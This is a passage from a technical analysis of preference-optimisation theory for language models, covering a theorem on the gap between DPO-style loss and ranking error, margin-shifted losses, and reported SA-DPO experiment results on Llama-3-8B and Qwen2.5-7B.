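In the proof, all the data is on one such pair, and people always prefer the same response. The zero function has a loss of 0.693 and ranks the pair wrongly, because ties are resolved in favour of the other response. When e is 0.01, the best function in the family ranks the pair correctly, but its loss is at least 0.688. The two losses differ by at most 0.005, while the ranking errors are 1 and 0. As e shrinks, the difference in loss approaches zero, but the difference in ranking error stays at 1.

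The two results are consistent because they measure excess loss against different baselines. Wills and colleagues compare a policy with the best of all predictors, while Mohri and Zhong compare it with the best function in the family. On this pair, the best of all predictors has a loss of zero, so the zero function's excess loss is 0.693. The calibration inequality then bounds the shortfall by 1.18, which is valid but uninformative because no shortfall can exceed 1.

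If the family contains the true reward and people follow the Bradley-Terry model, the two starting points coincide, as Mohri and Zhong show, and the damaging example no longer arises. When every function in the family scores two responses within 0.01 of each other, so does the true reward. People then choose between the two almost at random, and ranking them wrongly lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. So the theorem doesn't undermine recovery under the recovery theorem's assumptions. It applies when people firmly prefer one of two responses that every function in the family scores almost equally.

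Mohri and Zhong write in their abstract that minimizing the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. Their theorem is about the gap between a model's loss and the best loss in the family, which can be zero even when the loss is large. A loss close to zero guarantees good ranking, because every label the model ranks wrongly has a loss of at least log 2. At an average loss of 0.01, the model can misrank at most 1.4% of the labels.

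It's also unclear that language models are equicontinuous, as the theorem requires. A family of models that can rank a pair correctly and multiply its scores by any constant can make the difference between the two scores arbitrarily large, so it isn't equicontinuous. Mohri and Zhong use this in another theorem, which restores the guarantee when the data cover finitely many pairs, people's preferences are deterministic and the model can scale its scores freely. Real models fall somewhere between these cases, since they could in principle separate any two texts but train for only a limited number of steps.

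### Margins as a remedy

Their remedy is to subtract a margin γ > 0 from the winner's lead u, which makes the loss on each label −log σ(u − γ). The model then has to favour the winner by more than γ before the loss becomes small. They prove that the excess ranking error is at most the excess shifted loss divided by log(1 + e^γ), plus an approximation gap that measures how far the family is from being able to meet the margin.

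This bound is no better than before for the pair of near-synonyms that motivated the remedy. The approximation gap alone is 0.994 when γ = 1 and scores can differ by at most 0.01. Mohri and Zhong do point out that the gap is positive whenever the margin exceeds the largest score difference the model can produce.

A margin also changes what the loss recovers. If people prefer B to A and C to B with log-odds of 1, and C to A with log-odds of 2, the shifted loss with γ = 1 is lowest at reward differences of 1.65, 1.65 and 2.88. All three are larger than the log-odds, and no reward function produces all of them, because the first two sum to 3.30 rather than 2.88. A developer who wants π* should therefore not use a margin, even if it improves the ranking of difficult pairs.

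Because a fixed margin forces the model to separate responses that mean the same, Mohri and Zhong propose structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), in which the margin is proportional to the distance in meaning between the responses. In a test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms, DPO ended with a loss of 0.170 and an average gap of 1.70 between the responses, and SA-DPO with a loss of 0.003 and a gap of 6.32. They present this as a success for SA-DPO, but the method was supposed to separate synonyms less, and it separated them almost four times as far. The two loss functions are also nearly identical when the distance is close to zero, so something else in the training set-up probably caused the difference.

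The results on ordinary data are more convincing. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback five times with each method, including SimPO, an earlier method with a fixed margin and no reference policy. The table gives the share of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
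| Most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, an automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's answers to DPO's 58.5% of the time. The gain is largest on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart, as the theory predicts. These experiments measure ranking and answer quality, not how close either method comes to π*.
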